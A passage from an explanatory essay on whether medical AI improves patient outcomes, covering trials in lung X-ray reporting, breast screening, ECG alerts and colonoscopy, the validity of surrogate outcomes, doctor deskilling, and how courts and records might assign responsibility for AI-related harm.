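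Those patients were still at the hospital when the report was ready. When a report takes 34 hours, the patient has gone home, and the hospital has to call them back and find a slot for the CT scan. In LungIMPACT, only 172 patients had a CT scan on the day of their X-ray. When UCLH Biomedical Research Centre announced the results, Woznitza said the bottleneck was everything that happens after the reporting, rather than the reporting itself.

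LungIMPACT doesn't show whether AI helps radiologists read X-rays, because they could see its markings in both groups. Acting on the markings more often might help. Of the 558 people with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that was abnormal according to the AI but normal according to the radiology report. They waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days for people whose X-ray was abnormal according to both. But the AI also raised many false alarms. Expert reviewers rejected 11,284 of its markings for opacities (white patches) alone, and sending all those patients for CT would make the queue longer for everyone.

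Patients may also skip the next appointment. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024) describes a trial in which AI checked young people with diabetes for eye disease. Of the 25 it flagged, 16 (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months, compared with 22% of the group that had no AI examination. People seem to respond better to a warning about their own eyes than to general advice to have them checked, but more than a third of those flagged still didn't go. The AI's specificity was only 79%, so some of those who went probably didn't have the disease.

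### From finding a disease to preventing harm

Breast screening provides the best recent evidence on whether AI that finds more disease also prevents harm. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

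According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. These results alone don't show that women benefited, because the extra cancers could have been overdiagnoses. One way to check is to count interval cancers, which appear after a negative screening and before the next one is due. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer of them should appear in that interval.

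Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, but they didn't show that it lowered the rate.

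Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no loss of specificity. That sounds more conclusive than the result for interval cancers, but it depends on how the trial defined sensitivity. It was the share of all cancers, counting both those found at screening and interval cancers, that screening found. With AI, that was

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%.

Suppose the AI had found the same number of extra cancers but had not prevented a single interval cancer. Sensitivity would have been

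6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%.

So about two thirds of the improvement would have appeared even if every extra cancer had been harmless.

The AI found about seven extra cancers for each interval cancer avoided. Some of the other six would probably have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused trouble. Following the women through later screenings would help to tell these apart. The comparison group's total number of cancers should gradually catch up if the AI only found cancers earlier, but would stay lower if some of the extra cancers were harmless.

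Some evidence suggests that the extra detection was useful. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, but not for cancers still confined to the ducts or lobules, which are more often harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 cm or had spread further (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues reported these figures only descriptively, and the differences could be due to chance. The figures also don't show whether fewer interval cancers would mean fewer deaths. But a screening service short of radiologists would still benefit from results at least as good with much less work, even if the women are no healthier.

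In the mammography research, detection rates were also available much sooner than outcomes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes the trial's first analysis, of 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The researchers could publish that result without waiting to see which women developed cancer over the next two years. Other studies have reported only detection rates. AI-STREAM, a Korean study without random assignment, found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 when radiologists used AI and 5.0 when they didn't.

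### Hospital trials that counted deaths

Enough hospital patients die within weeks or months for researchers to compare death rates. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial in Taiwan of 15,965 patients under 39 doctors. AI used each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of dying, and warned the doctor when the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The death rate was 17% lower with alerts (interval 1% to 30%).

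The benefit came mainly from patients with high-risk ECGs. Their death rate was 31% lower in the alert group, and they received more intensive care. This is what one would expect if the alerts worked, but the researchers couldn't fully explain how the alerts saved lives. Among the high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the other group. That twelvefold difference looks too large to come from a warning message, and the confidence interval for the reduction is very wide, from 44% to 99%.

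Taj and colleagues add that the trial randomised individual patients. The same doctor could therefore have patients in both groups, which may have made the benefit look smaller. But if intensive care beds were scarce, patients with alerts might have taken beds from patients without alerts, which would make the benefit look larger. Randomising whole hospitals would largely avoid both problems.

A second trial of AI that reads ECGs, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), had a different result. The AI looked for signs of a heart that pumps out too little blood with each beat, which doctors normally confirm with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Doctors ordered one for 17.1% of patients in the AI group and 17.3% of the others. In the AI group, 4.3% of patients died, compared with 4.5% of the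 others. The AI's alerts didn't lead to more scans, so there was little reason to expect fewer deaths.

*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that showed how each patient's risk of a sudden decline was changing. The trial covered 10,422 stays on an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia. The predictions were informative, since patients whose risk score spiked stayed in hospital twice as long as others (6.8 days against 3.4). The researchers trained staff to use the display but didn't require any particular response. The display made no difference to the number of hours patients spent free of events such as cardiac arrest, emergency surgery or an emergency transfer to intensive care.

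Staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with the display, and tended to put sicker patients in those beds. They evidently thought the display was useful, but moving patients undermined the random assignment. Keim-Malpass and colleagues excluded the rest of a patient's stay after a move, so the analysis lost information about some of the patients who might have benefited most.

The trial also counted an emergency transfer to intensive care as a bad event. The results of CONCERN, another early warning system, suggest that counting transfers this way can be misleading. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* (2025), CONCERN calculates an hourly risk score partly from how often nurses check on a patient. Nurses often check more when they are worried, and the score shows their worry to the rest of the team.

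Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* describes a trial that compared hospital units with and without CONCERN. Units that used it had a lower risk of death and a 24.9% higher risk of unplanned transfers to intensive care. If those transfers helped save lives, the Virginia trial would have counted part of a successful response as a failure. A 35% reduction in deaths is very large for a warning system, so other hospitals should try to reproduce it before relying on it.

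Two Korean studies of software that predicts cardiac arrest also had encouraging results, but neither was randomised. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) covered 164,761 admissions to three hospitals and found 21% fewer cardiac arrests on the wards and 15% fewer deaths in hospital after the software came into use. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) compared patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with those they didn't. As in the study of the TREWS sepsis alert, the two groups may have had different chances of survival before staff responded. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, have published a plan for a randomised trial that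 introduces such a system in stages. Some of these researchers work for VUNO, a Korean company that develops medical AI.

### What separates success from failure

| Trial | What changed in the patient's care | Result for patients |
|---|---|---|
| AI Consult in Kenya | Better-rated notes, lower spending on antibiotics | No clear difference in treatment failure |
| LungIMPACT | Faster reports, but no faster CT scans | No clear difference in cancer stage |
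| MASAI | More cancers found at screening | Perhaps fewer interval cancers |
| ECG alert for risk of death | More intensive care for high-risk patients | Fewer deaths |
| ECG alert for a weak heart | No more heart scans | No difference in deaths |
| Virginia risk display | No required response | No difference in serious events |
| CONCERN | More transfers to intensive care | Fewer deaths |

The AI's accuracy doesn't explain this pattern well. AI Consult's serious warnings were mostly sound, and the Virginia display identified patients who would have long stays. In both trials that found fewer deaths, patients received more intensive care. In the others, treatment changed little or the researchers couldn't yet tell whether the change had helped.

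The number of patients who benefit also depends on how high their risk was to begin with. In the Taiwanese trial, 4.3% of the comparison group died, so a 17% reduction prevented seven deaths per 1,000 patients. In Kenya, about 0.4% of the comparison group died or were admitted to hospital, so the same relative reduction would prevent fewer than one of these events per 1,000 patients. An AI system could be equally effective in both settings but appear to work only in the Taiwanese one.

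Hospitals also need the capacity to respond. A doctor can reach a patient who is already in a hospital bed within minutes of a warning, but in LungIMPACT, patients with a suspicious X-ray still needed an appointment. Developers who want to improve health may therefore achieve more by choosing a problem that staff can act on immediately than by making an already good model slightly more accurate.

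These explanations come from comparing a handful of trials after their results were known, and the trials differed in many other ways. Changing treatment also doesn't always help patients. In South Korea, thyroid scans led to a lot of surgery with little or no benefit. In the two trials with fewer deaths, the effect might be smaller if the trials were repeated, since chance makes some effects look larger than they are and striking results attract more attention.

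### A trial that could settle the question

None of the trials in the table directly tests whether a more accurate AI makes patients healthier. Most compared care with and without AI, while LungIMPACT compared two ways of using the same AI. A benefit in such a trial might come from the AI's accuracy, or simply from the AI reminding a doctor to look at the patient again. A direct test would give clinicians the same tool with models of different accuracy and compare their patients' outcomes.

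AI Consult would be easy to test in this way because Penda designed it to work with any language model. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to GPT-4o, a more accurate current model or no AI. They should randomize within each clinic, so that the groups are spread more evenly across clinics than they were in the Kenyan trial. A hospital would be a better place to start than a primary care clinic, though, because a diagnosis could change the outcome for more of its patients.

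The trial should also vary how staff respond. In each group with AI, half the clinicians could use it as they liked, while the other half would have to act on every serious warning or record a reason for rejecting it. If the more accurate model saved more lives only when clinicians had to respond, then accuracy matters, but patients lose its benefit under ordinary use. If requiring a response helped equally with both models, hospitals should spend money on responding to warnings before buying a better model. If neither the more accurate model nor the required response helped, the available treatments might not work well enough, or the trial might have been too small.

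For lung cancer, researchers could randomise days in the X-ray department to four arrangements: usual care, AI that reads X-rays while the patient waits, same-day CT for patients whom a radiographer thinks suspicious, or both AI and same-day CT. Usual care would have to exclude the AI's markings, unlike in LungIMPACT. They would record the stage of each cancer and later deaths as well as waiting times. Only about 6 in 1,000 X-rays in LungIMPACT led to a lung cancer diagnosis, so the trial would need many hospitals and several years. The hospitals would also have to keep CT slots free for patients who might not need them. If same-day CT worked as well without AI, hospitals would know to spend the money on scanners and staff instead of AI.

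## Can early signs of benefit stand in for final outcomes?

Trials that wait for cancers or deaths can take so long that the software they test is replaced before they end, so researchers often count a surrogate instead, such as the polyps a doctor finds in the bowel. How useful the result is to patients depends on how well finding more polyps predicts fewer cancers or deaths.

### What makes a surrogate valid

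A surrogate is valid if a treatment's effect on it reliably predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome that matters to patients. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome isn't enough. For example, people with grey hair are more likely to die in the next ten years than people without it, but dyeing their hair doesn't lower that risk.

The best-known failure of a surrogate outcome involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats had already decreased after taking them. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died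 (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs reduced the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate, apparently because they could also trigger more dangerous rhythms in a damaged heart.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate. Once researchers know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient had should not improve their prediction of the outcome. This means the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate. The count of extra beats in CAST didn't meet this definition, because the drugs also had a lethal effect that the count didn't capture.

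Few surrogates meet Prentice's standard, so researchers often use a looser test. They collect trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and check whether trials with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. Blood pressure does well on this test, because drugs that lower it more have generally prevented more strokes.

### AI and polyp detection

Most bowel cancers grow from polyps, which doctors can usually remove when they find them during a colonoscopy. AI software marks anything in the camera's video that looks like a polyp. Researchers mostly judge the software by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. In studies from before AI was used, patients of doctors with high detection rates were less likely to get bowel cancer later,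 which made the rate look like a good surrogate for cancer outcomes.

The software clearly raises it. Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, summarise 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies with at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
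| Colonoscopies with an advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Colonoscopies with a polyp of a harmless type | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Advanced adenomas are larger or more abnormal than others and more likely to become cancer. On these figures, about one in 20 of the extra adenomas was advanced, and the data are also consistent with no increase in advanced adenomas.

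Adenoma detection has also risen outside ordinary trials. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomised rollout of the software at American veterans' hospitals, which compared 42 sites that received it with 97 that didn't.

But the older studies may not apply to AI. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), guidance for England's health service, clinical experts suggest that doctors in those studies found more adenomas because they had better technique and saw more of the bowel wall. Those advantages would help them find dangerous polyps as well as harmless ones. AI can only mark what is on the screen, and doctors rarely miss a large polyp in plain view.

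Early signs of benefit could mislead researchers. In an invented example, 480 of 1,000 patients have a harmless adenoma, and 20 have one that will become cancer unless a doctor removes it.

| | Harmless adenomas found | Dangerous adenomas found | Detection rate | Later cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty doctor | 290 | 10 | 30% | 10 |
| Careful doctor | 384 | 16 | 40% | 4 |
| Hasty doctor with AI | 390 | 10 | 40% | 10 |

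In this example, the AI raises the hasty doctor's detection rate from 30% to 40% but prevents no cancers, even though a comparison of the two doctors would suggest that such an increase prevents six. Real software probably does prevent some. In six studies with 2,018 patients, it cut the share of adenomas that doctors missed from 35% to 16%, and some of the extra adenomas found were presumably dangerous.

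### A simulation of cancers and deaths

None of the 44 trials counted cancers or deaths, so Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025) simulated them over ten years in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*. They modelled four groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69. In two groups, everyone had a colonoscopy, with or without AI. In the other two groups, people had one only after a stool test found blood.

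| Per 100,000 people over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, colonoscopy for everyone | 824 | 713 | 111 fewer |
| Cancers, colonoscopy after a stool test | 5,820 | 5,770 | 50 fewer |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies, colonoscopy for everyone | 26,453 | 32,819 | 6,366 more |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies, colonoscopy after a stool test | 52,263 | 53,082 | 819 more |

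When everyone gets a colonoscopy, about 57 more people need follow-up for each cancer prevented, compared with about 16 more when colonoscopy follows a stool test. Bretthauer and colleagues report that simulated deaths from bowel cancer fall from 15 to 13 per 10,000 people. Rates of bleeding and bowel perforation stayed almost the same, so finding harmless polyps harms patients much less than finding harmless thyroid tumours did in South Korea.

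All these estimates are very uncertain. With colonoscopy for everyone, the range is from 430 fewer cancers per 100,000 people to 210 more. The model also assumes that everyone attends every screening and follow-up appointment.

The simulation assumes that adenoma detection is a valid surrogate, so it can't test whether that is true. It converts the rise in detection from the AI trials into cancers prevented, using a study of how doctors' detection rates relate to their patients' later cancers. If AI delivered only a third of the expected benefit because most of the extra adenomas are small, it would prevent 37 cancers instead of 111, and about 170 more people would need follow-up for each cancer prevented.

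The results also depend on how effective colonoscopy is without AI. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes a more hopeful model from 2022, in which screening reduced deaths from bowel cancer by 48.7% without AI and 52.3% with it, and AI saved $57 per person. The best trial evidence on screening shows a smaller estimated benefit. In NordICC, a trial of 84,583 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, researchers offered a single colonoscopy to a third of the participants, chosen at random. *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg, 2026) reports that after 13 years, bowel cancer was 19% less common in the group offered screening (1.46% against 1.80%). Deaths from it were 12% less common (0.41% against 0.47%), but that difference could be due to chance. Among people who had the colonoscopy,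 deaths from bowel cancer fell by an estimated 30%, with an interval from 74% fewer to 25% more.

So even a fall in cancers isn't a reliable guide to the fall in deaths. Treatment has improved, and deaths in the unscreened group were little more than half what the researchers expected when they planned the trial. Oslo University Hospital suggests that screening might be worthwhile for preventing cancer even if it doesn't prevent deaths. This seems reasonable, since people who never get bowel cancer avoid surgery and perhaps chemotherapy, which makes cancer an outcome in its own right as well as a surrogate for death.

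### Three panels, three answers

In March 2025, three expert panels published advice on AI in colonoscopy, based largely on the same trials and simulation. A panel convened with the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) suggested not using it routinely (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*). The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) panel made no recommendation in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) panel recommended it (Bretthauer and colleagues).

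| | BMJ panel | AGA | ESGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Weakly against routine use | None | Weakly in favour |
| Patients covered | Adults having a colonoscopy for any reason | Adults having a colonoscopy | Only those having screening or polyp surveillance |
| Panel members | Clinicians, methodologists and patients | Clinicians and methodologists | Clinicians |

All three panels agreed that AI finds more adenomas and that the evidence on cancers and deaths is weak. The AGA called the detection rate an important surrogate, but its main doubt was how far improving that rate would reduce cancer. The Hospitalist (2025) quotes Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA panel, as saying the simulation "included a lot of assumptions". The AGA also expected the software to improve, which is a reason to wait.

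The BMJ and European panels then weighed the possible benefit against the burdens. Foroutan and colleagues cite research in which patients valued living longer and good care, but worried about anxiety, overdiagnosis and more frequent surveillance. The BMJ panel gave these worries more weight because the burdens were likely to affect many people, while the benefit was small and might not exist. The European panel gave more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer, and thought that most well-informed patients who had already agreed to a colonoscopy would want the AI. It voted 13 to 6 in favor, with the minority thinking the benefit too small to justify the extra surveillance and overdiagnosis.

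According to Bretthauer and colleagues, the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about AI polyp detection, so it inferred them, and the European panel did the same. Researchers could instead tell people that, by the best available estimate, AI would spare 11 in 10,000 from cancer and send 635 more for follow-up, but that the true benefit might be zero, and then ask whether they would want it.

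*Same evidence but different recommendations*, a letter published that September, attributes the split partly to who was on each panel. The one panel that recommended against AI was also the only one that included patients, while the only panel made up entirely of clinicians recommended in favour. That is suggestive, but three panels are too few to show that membership made the difference.

In March 2026, NICE took another approach and allowed English hospitals to use six of the products for four years while the companies collect more evidence, including on cancers that appear after a colonoscopy. NICE's committee was unsure whether the products find more of the polyps that matter, and each had a roughly 50% chance of being good value for money. The AGA plans to revisit its advice within a year or two of publishing it and wants future research to focus on cancers after colonoscopy, not just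 polyps.

Some evidence on those cancers now comes from an analysis of American health records, reported in GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026). The rate of interval bowel cancers, those that appear between one colonoscopy and the next, was nearly half what it had been before AI. But according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*, the researchers compared patients from 2015 to 2019 with patients from 2022 to 2025. They matched the two groups on age and other characteristics, but anything else that changed in those years could also have lowered the rate. The fall is also suspiciously large, because the European simulation predicted a drop of only about a third in cancers after colonoscopy even with AI used for everyone, and many of the later American patients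 presumably had no AI.

### Whether doctors lose skill

AI could also affect patients who are examined without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started to use AI for some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The uncertainty interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

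Doctors who get used to a box around each polyp may search the screen less carefully when there is no box. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so the patients may also have differed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that doctors may also have been more hurried, because the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods (Science Media Centre España, 2025).

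If doctors lose skill after they start using AI, the AI could look more helpful than it is. Suppose the Polish doctors found adenomas in 30% of patients when using AI. That would be 7.6 percentage points higher than their rate without AI in the same months, but only 1.6 points higher than their rate before AI was introduced. A trial in which each doctor works both with and without AI could therefore overstate the benefit, and the detection rate with AI would not reveal the problem.

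Later work is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
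| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but not the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Pedersen and colleagues also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, and if the Polish doctors were mostly missing tiny adenomas, this may have done their patients very little harm. A fall in the detection rate, like a rise, is hard to translate into a number of cancers. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without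 AI did not decline, but doctors may improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

### Interval cancers in breast screening

In breast screening, the number of interval cancers is a surrogate closer to what patients care about than the detection rate. These cancers are usually found because the woman notices a symptom, so a tumour that would never cause symptoms is unlikely to be among them. Finding more harmless tumours therefore raises the detection rate but has little effect on the number of interval cancers, so a fall in that number is better evidence that screening has caught harmful cancers.

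A lower interval cancer rate isn't proof that fewer women will die. Some interval cancers grow so fast that finding them a few months earlier makes no difference, and others are curable when the woman finds the lump herself. The rate also doesn't count the harm of overdiagnosis. A system could prevent one interval cancer and send five women for needless surgery, and its rate would still improve, so researchers need to report the total number of cancers too. To validate the interval cancer rate as a surrogate for deaths, they would need several trials that measured both.

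Interval cancers are also rare. The MASAI trial of AI in Swedish breast screening found 12% fewer with AI, but couldn't rule out an increase. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to detect a fall of that size reliably, according to the sample-size formula given earlier, roughly 11 times as many as MASAI had. If earlier detection saved one in ten of the women who avoided an interval cancer, it would prevent about two deaths per 100,000 women screened, too few for any single trial to detect.

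### Studies that could settle the matter

A suitable trial for colonoscopy is already under way. The University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes* describes ACCEPT, which is due to assign about 220,000 people in European and Japanese screening programmes to colonoscopy with or without AI. It will measure adenoma detection first, and cancers and deaths later. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*, a registry entry that appears to describe the same trial, lists ten years of follow-up. ACCEPT had enrolled 10,000 people by April 2024, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) described it as still in progress in February 2026. The full results are therefore unlikely before the late 2030s.

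The choice of outcome will decide what ACCEPT can show. If the European simulation of colonoscopy for everyone is right, these are the numbers of people a trial would need:

| Outcome | Without AI, per 10,000 | With AI, per 10,000 | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found after the colonoscopy | 34 | 23 | 37,000 |
| All bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 97,000 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 550,000 |

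Counting only cancers found after the colonoscopy is the most efficient measure because it excludes cancers that doctors would find with or without AI. With about 110,000 people in each group, ACCEPT could detect the predicted fall in cancers but not the predicted fall in deaths. It is less likely to detect a benefit if most of its participants have colonoscopies because of a positive stool test, since the simulation predicts a smaller benefit for them.

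The Polish centres in the study by Budzyń and colleagues also take part in ACCEPT. If doctors in the trial work both with and without AI, any loss of skill will affect the comparison group. The American veterans' hospitals don't have this problem because the rollout assigned whole hospitals, so doctors at the 97 comparison sites had no AI from the rollout to get used to. Researchers recorded about 35,000 colonoscopies at the sites with AI after it arrived and 75,000 at the others. They could link these patients to cancer records and count later cancers without recruiting anyone. Such a study might still be too small, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results, but it could produce results years before ACCEPT.

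For breast screening, researchers could assign whole screening centres in several countries to AI or standard reading for several screening rounds. They would count interval cancers, advanced cancers and total cancers, and later pool the data on deaths. They could also have radiologists at the AI centres read a set of mammograms without AI each year, to check whether they are getting worse at finding cancer on their own.

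## Can outcome measures show who is responsible?

The ACCEPT trial may eventually show that AI in colonoscopy doesn't prevent cancer. Hospitals would then have spent years paying for software that didn't do what they bought it for, and they might want to hold the maker responsible. A patient whose cancer the software missed might also want to hold someone responsible.

Accountability means a particular person or organisation has to answer to another for something specific, and faces a consequence if the answer isn't good enough. For example, a company might have to show a health service every year that its sepsis alert lowers the death rate by one percentage point, or else refund its fee. A doctor might have to explain to a court why they dismissed an alert, and pay damages if the court finds the explanation unreasonable. Software can't refund money or lose a licence to practise, so developers,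 hospital managers and clinicians have to answer for it.

### Average benefit and harm to one patient

A health service can hold a company to a claimed average benefit just by comparing groups of patients. In the Taiwanese trial of an ECG alert, seven fewer patients per 1,000 died with the alert. Nobody can tell which patients it saved, but a hospital can decide whether the alert is worth buying without knowing that.

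To decide whether AI harmed an individual patient, a court has to work out what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. If the software misses a lung cancer and the patient dies, a doctor working alone might also have missed it, or found it too late to save him.

A company can keep its promise to cut missed cancers by a quarter and still harm some patients. Suppose doctors working alone miss 20 lung cancers in every 10,000 chest X-rays, and doctors using the company's AI miss 15. Doctors working alone would have missed only 10 of those 15. They overlooked the other five only because they trusted the software when it marked the X-rays as clear. The software therefore harmed five patients, while helping ten whose cancers doctors working alone would have missed.

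### From a relative risk to a probability

In most civil cases, the person suing has to show that the defendant's action more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. Studies of groups can supply a probability if certain assumptions hold. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people suffer some harm without an exposure and 15 in 1,000 suffer it with the exposure. The relative risk (RR) is 1.5. Of the 15 people harmed, 10 would have been harmed anyway, so the chance that the exposure caused the harm in any one of them is 5 in 15, or 33%. In general,

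probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR.

At a relative risk of 2, the probability that the exposure caused the harm is exactly 50%, which is still not "more likely than not". An American appeals court used this reasoning in 1995 in a case about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The court said the families' statistical evidence had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

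A threshold like this produces odd results when many people sue. If the relative risk is 1.5, the exposure caused a third of the injuries, but none of the injured people can prove that it caused theirs. All of them can win if the relative risk is 3, even though a third would have been injured anyway.

The formula assumes that the exposure caused the difference between the groups, and that the patient in court resembles the people in the study. It also assumes that the exposure never prevents the harm in anyone, and never just hastens a harm that would have happened anyway. Diagnostic AI often violates the assumption about prevention. In the X-ray example, the relative risk of a missed cancer is 15/20, or 0.75, so the formula gives a negative number. Yet a third of the patients with missed cancers (5 of 15) would have been diagnosed without the software, and a lawyer could not identify them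 from the average result alone.

Delay causes a similar problem in cancer cases. In *Gregg v Scott*, which reached Britain's highest court in 2005, a doctor told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was a lymphoma, and the nine-month delay cut the chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. Of 100 such patients, 58 would not be cured even with a prompt diagnosis and 75 would not be cured after the delay, so the delay accounts for 17 of the 75, or 23%. Gregg lost by three votes to two. Some American states would have let a patient claim for the lost chance itself, which avoids the all-or-nothing result but makes doctors pay some patients they didn't harm.

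### A record of each decision

Better evidence about one patient must come from that patient's case. A useful record would include the AI's output, the version and settings that produced it, the clinician's response, what the patient did next, and the patient's outcome. In Kenya, clinicians often ignored serious warnings from the model, so a record without their responses would have made the model look responsible for failures it had flagged.

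Here is such a record for an invented patient, a 61-year-old woman whose family doctor sent her for a chest X-ray because of a cough.

| | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| AI output, 3 March | Score of 0.62 for a nodule in the right lung |
| Version and settings | Version 4.2. The maker recommends an alert at 0.50, but the hospital raised the threshold to 0.70 in January |
| Clinician's response | The radiologist saw no alert and reported the X-ray as normal |
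| Patient's action | Told that the X-ray was clear, she came back in October when she coughed up blood |
| Outcome | Advanced lung cancer. She died two years later |

The model gave a score that would have produced an alert at the developer's setting. Without the record, the obvious conclusion would be that the AI missed a cancer. Investigators should start with the hospital, then ask the developer questions such as whether it warned hospitals what a higher threshold would do.

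To judge the radiologist's responsibility, the investigators can then mix the X-ray with 50 others and ask ten radiologists to read them all without knowing why. If nine spot the nodule, that would suggest the original radiologist was careless or rushed, while if only two do, that would suggest the nodule was very hard to see. The investigators should also ask how many X-rays the hospital expected the radiologist to read that day. The patient had no reason to return sooner, since the hospital had told her the X-ray was clear.

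A different record would point to someone else. If the model had scored the nodule at 0.05, investigators would look at the developer. Even a system with 95% sensitivity misses one cancer in 20, so they would need to check whether version 4.2 misses cancers more often than the developer claimed. If the radiologist had seen an alert and dismissed it, investigators would ask why, and whether most of the day's alerts had been false. If the radiologist had requested a CT scan and nobody had booked it, the hospital would be at fault, however well the AI and the radiologist had done.

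Even a complete record can't show whether an alert would have saved her. Suppose the hospital's logs show that radiologists order a CT scan after 80% of such alerts, and that CT finds 90% of these tumours. An alert in March would then have led to a diagnosis 72% of the time. Suppose also that 60% of such patients survive if doctors find the tumour in March, and 30% if they find it in October. With the alert, her risk of death would have been

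0.72 × 0.40 + 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.484.

Without it, the risk of death was 0.70. The probability that the hospital's setting caused her death is therefore 1 − 0.484/0.70, or about 31%. The investigators can be quite sure who changed the threshold and still think she would probably have died anyway.

The hospital can learn more by looking at all its patients. Suppose that in a year 800 X-rays score between 0.50 and 0.70, and that six of them show cancers that radiologists miss without an alert. At the lower threshold, radiologists would order 640 more CT scans and find about 4.3 of the six cancers earlier, which would prevent about 1.3 deaths. But each of the four or so families bereaved that year could show only a 31% chance that the lower threshold would have prevented the death, so the hospital might never lose in court. Whether it made a bad decision also depends on what else it could have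 done with 640 CT scans.

### What American rules ask for

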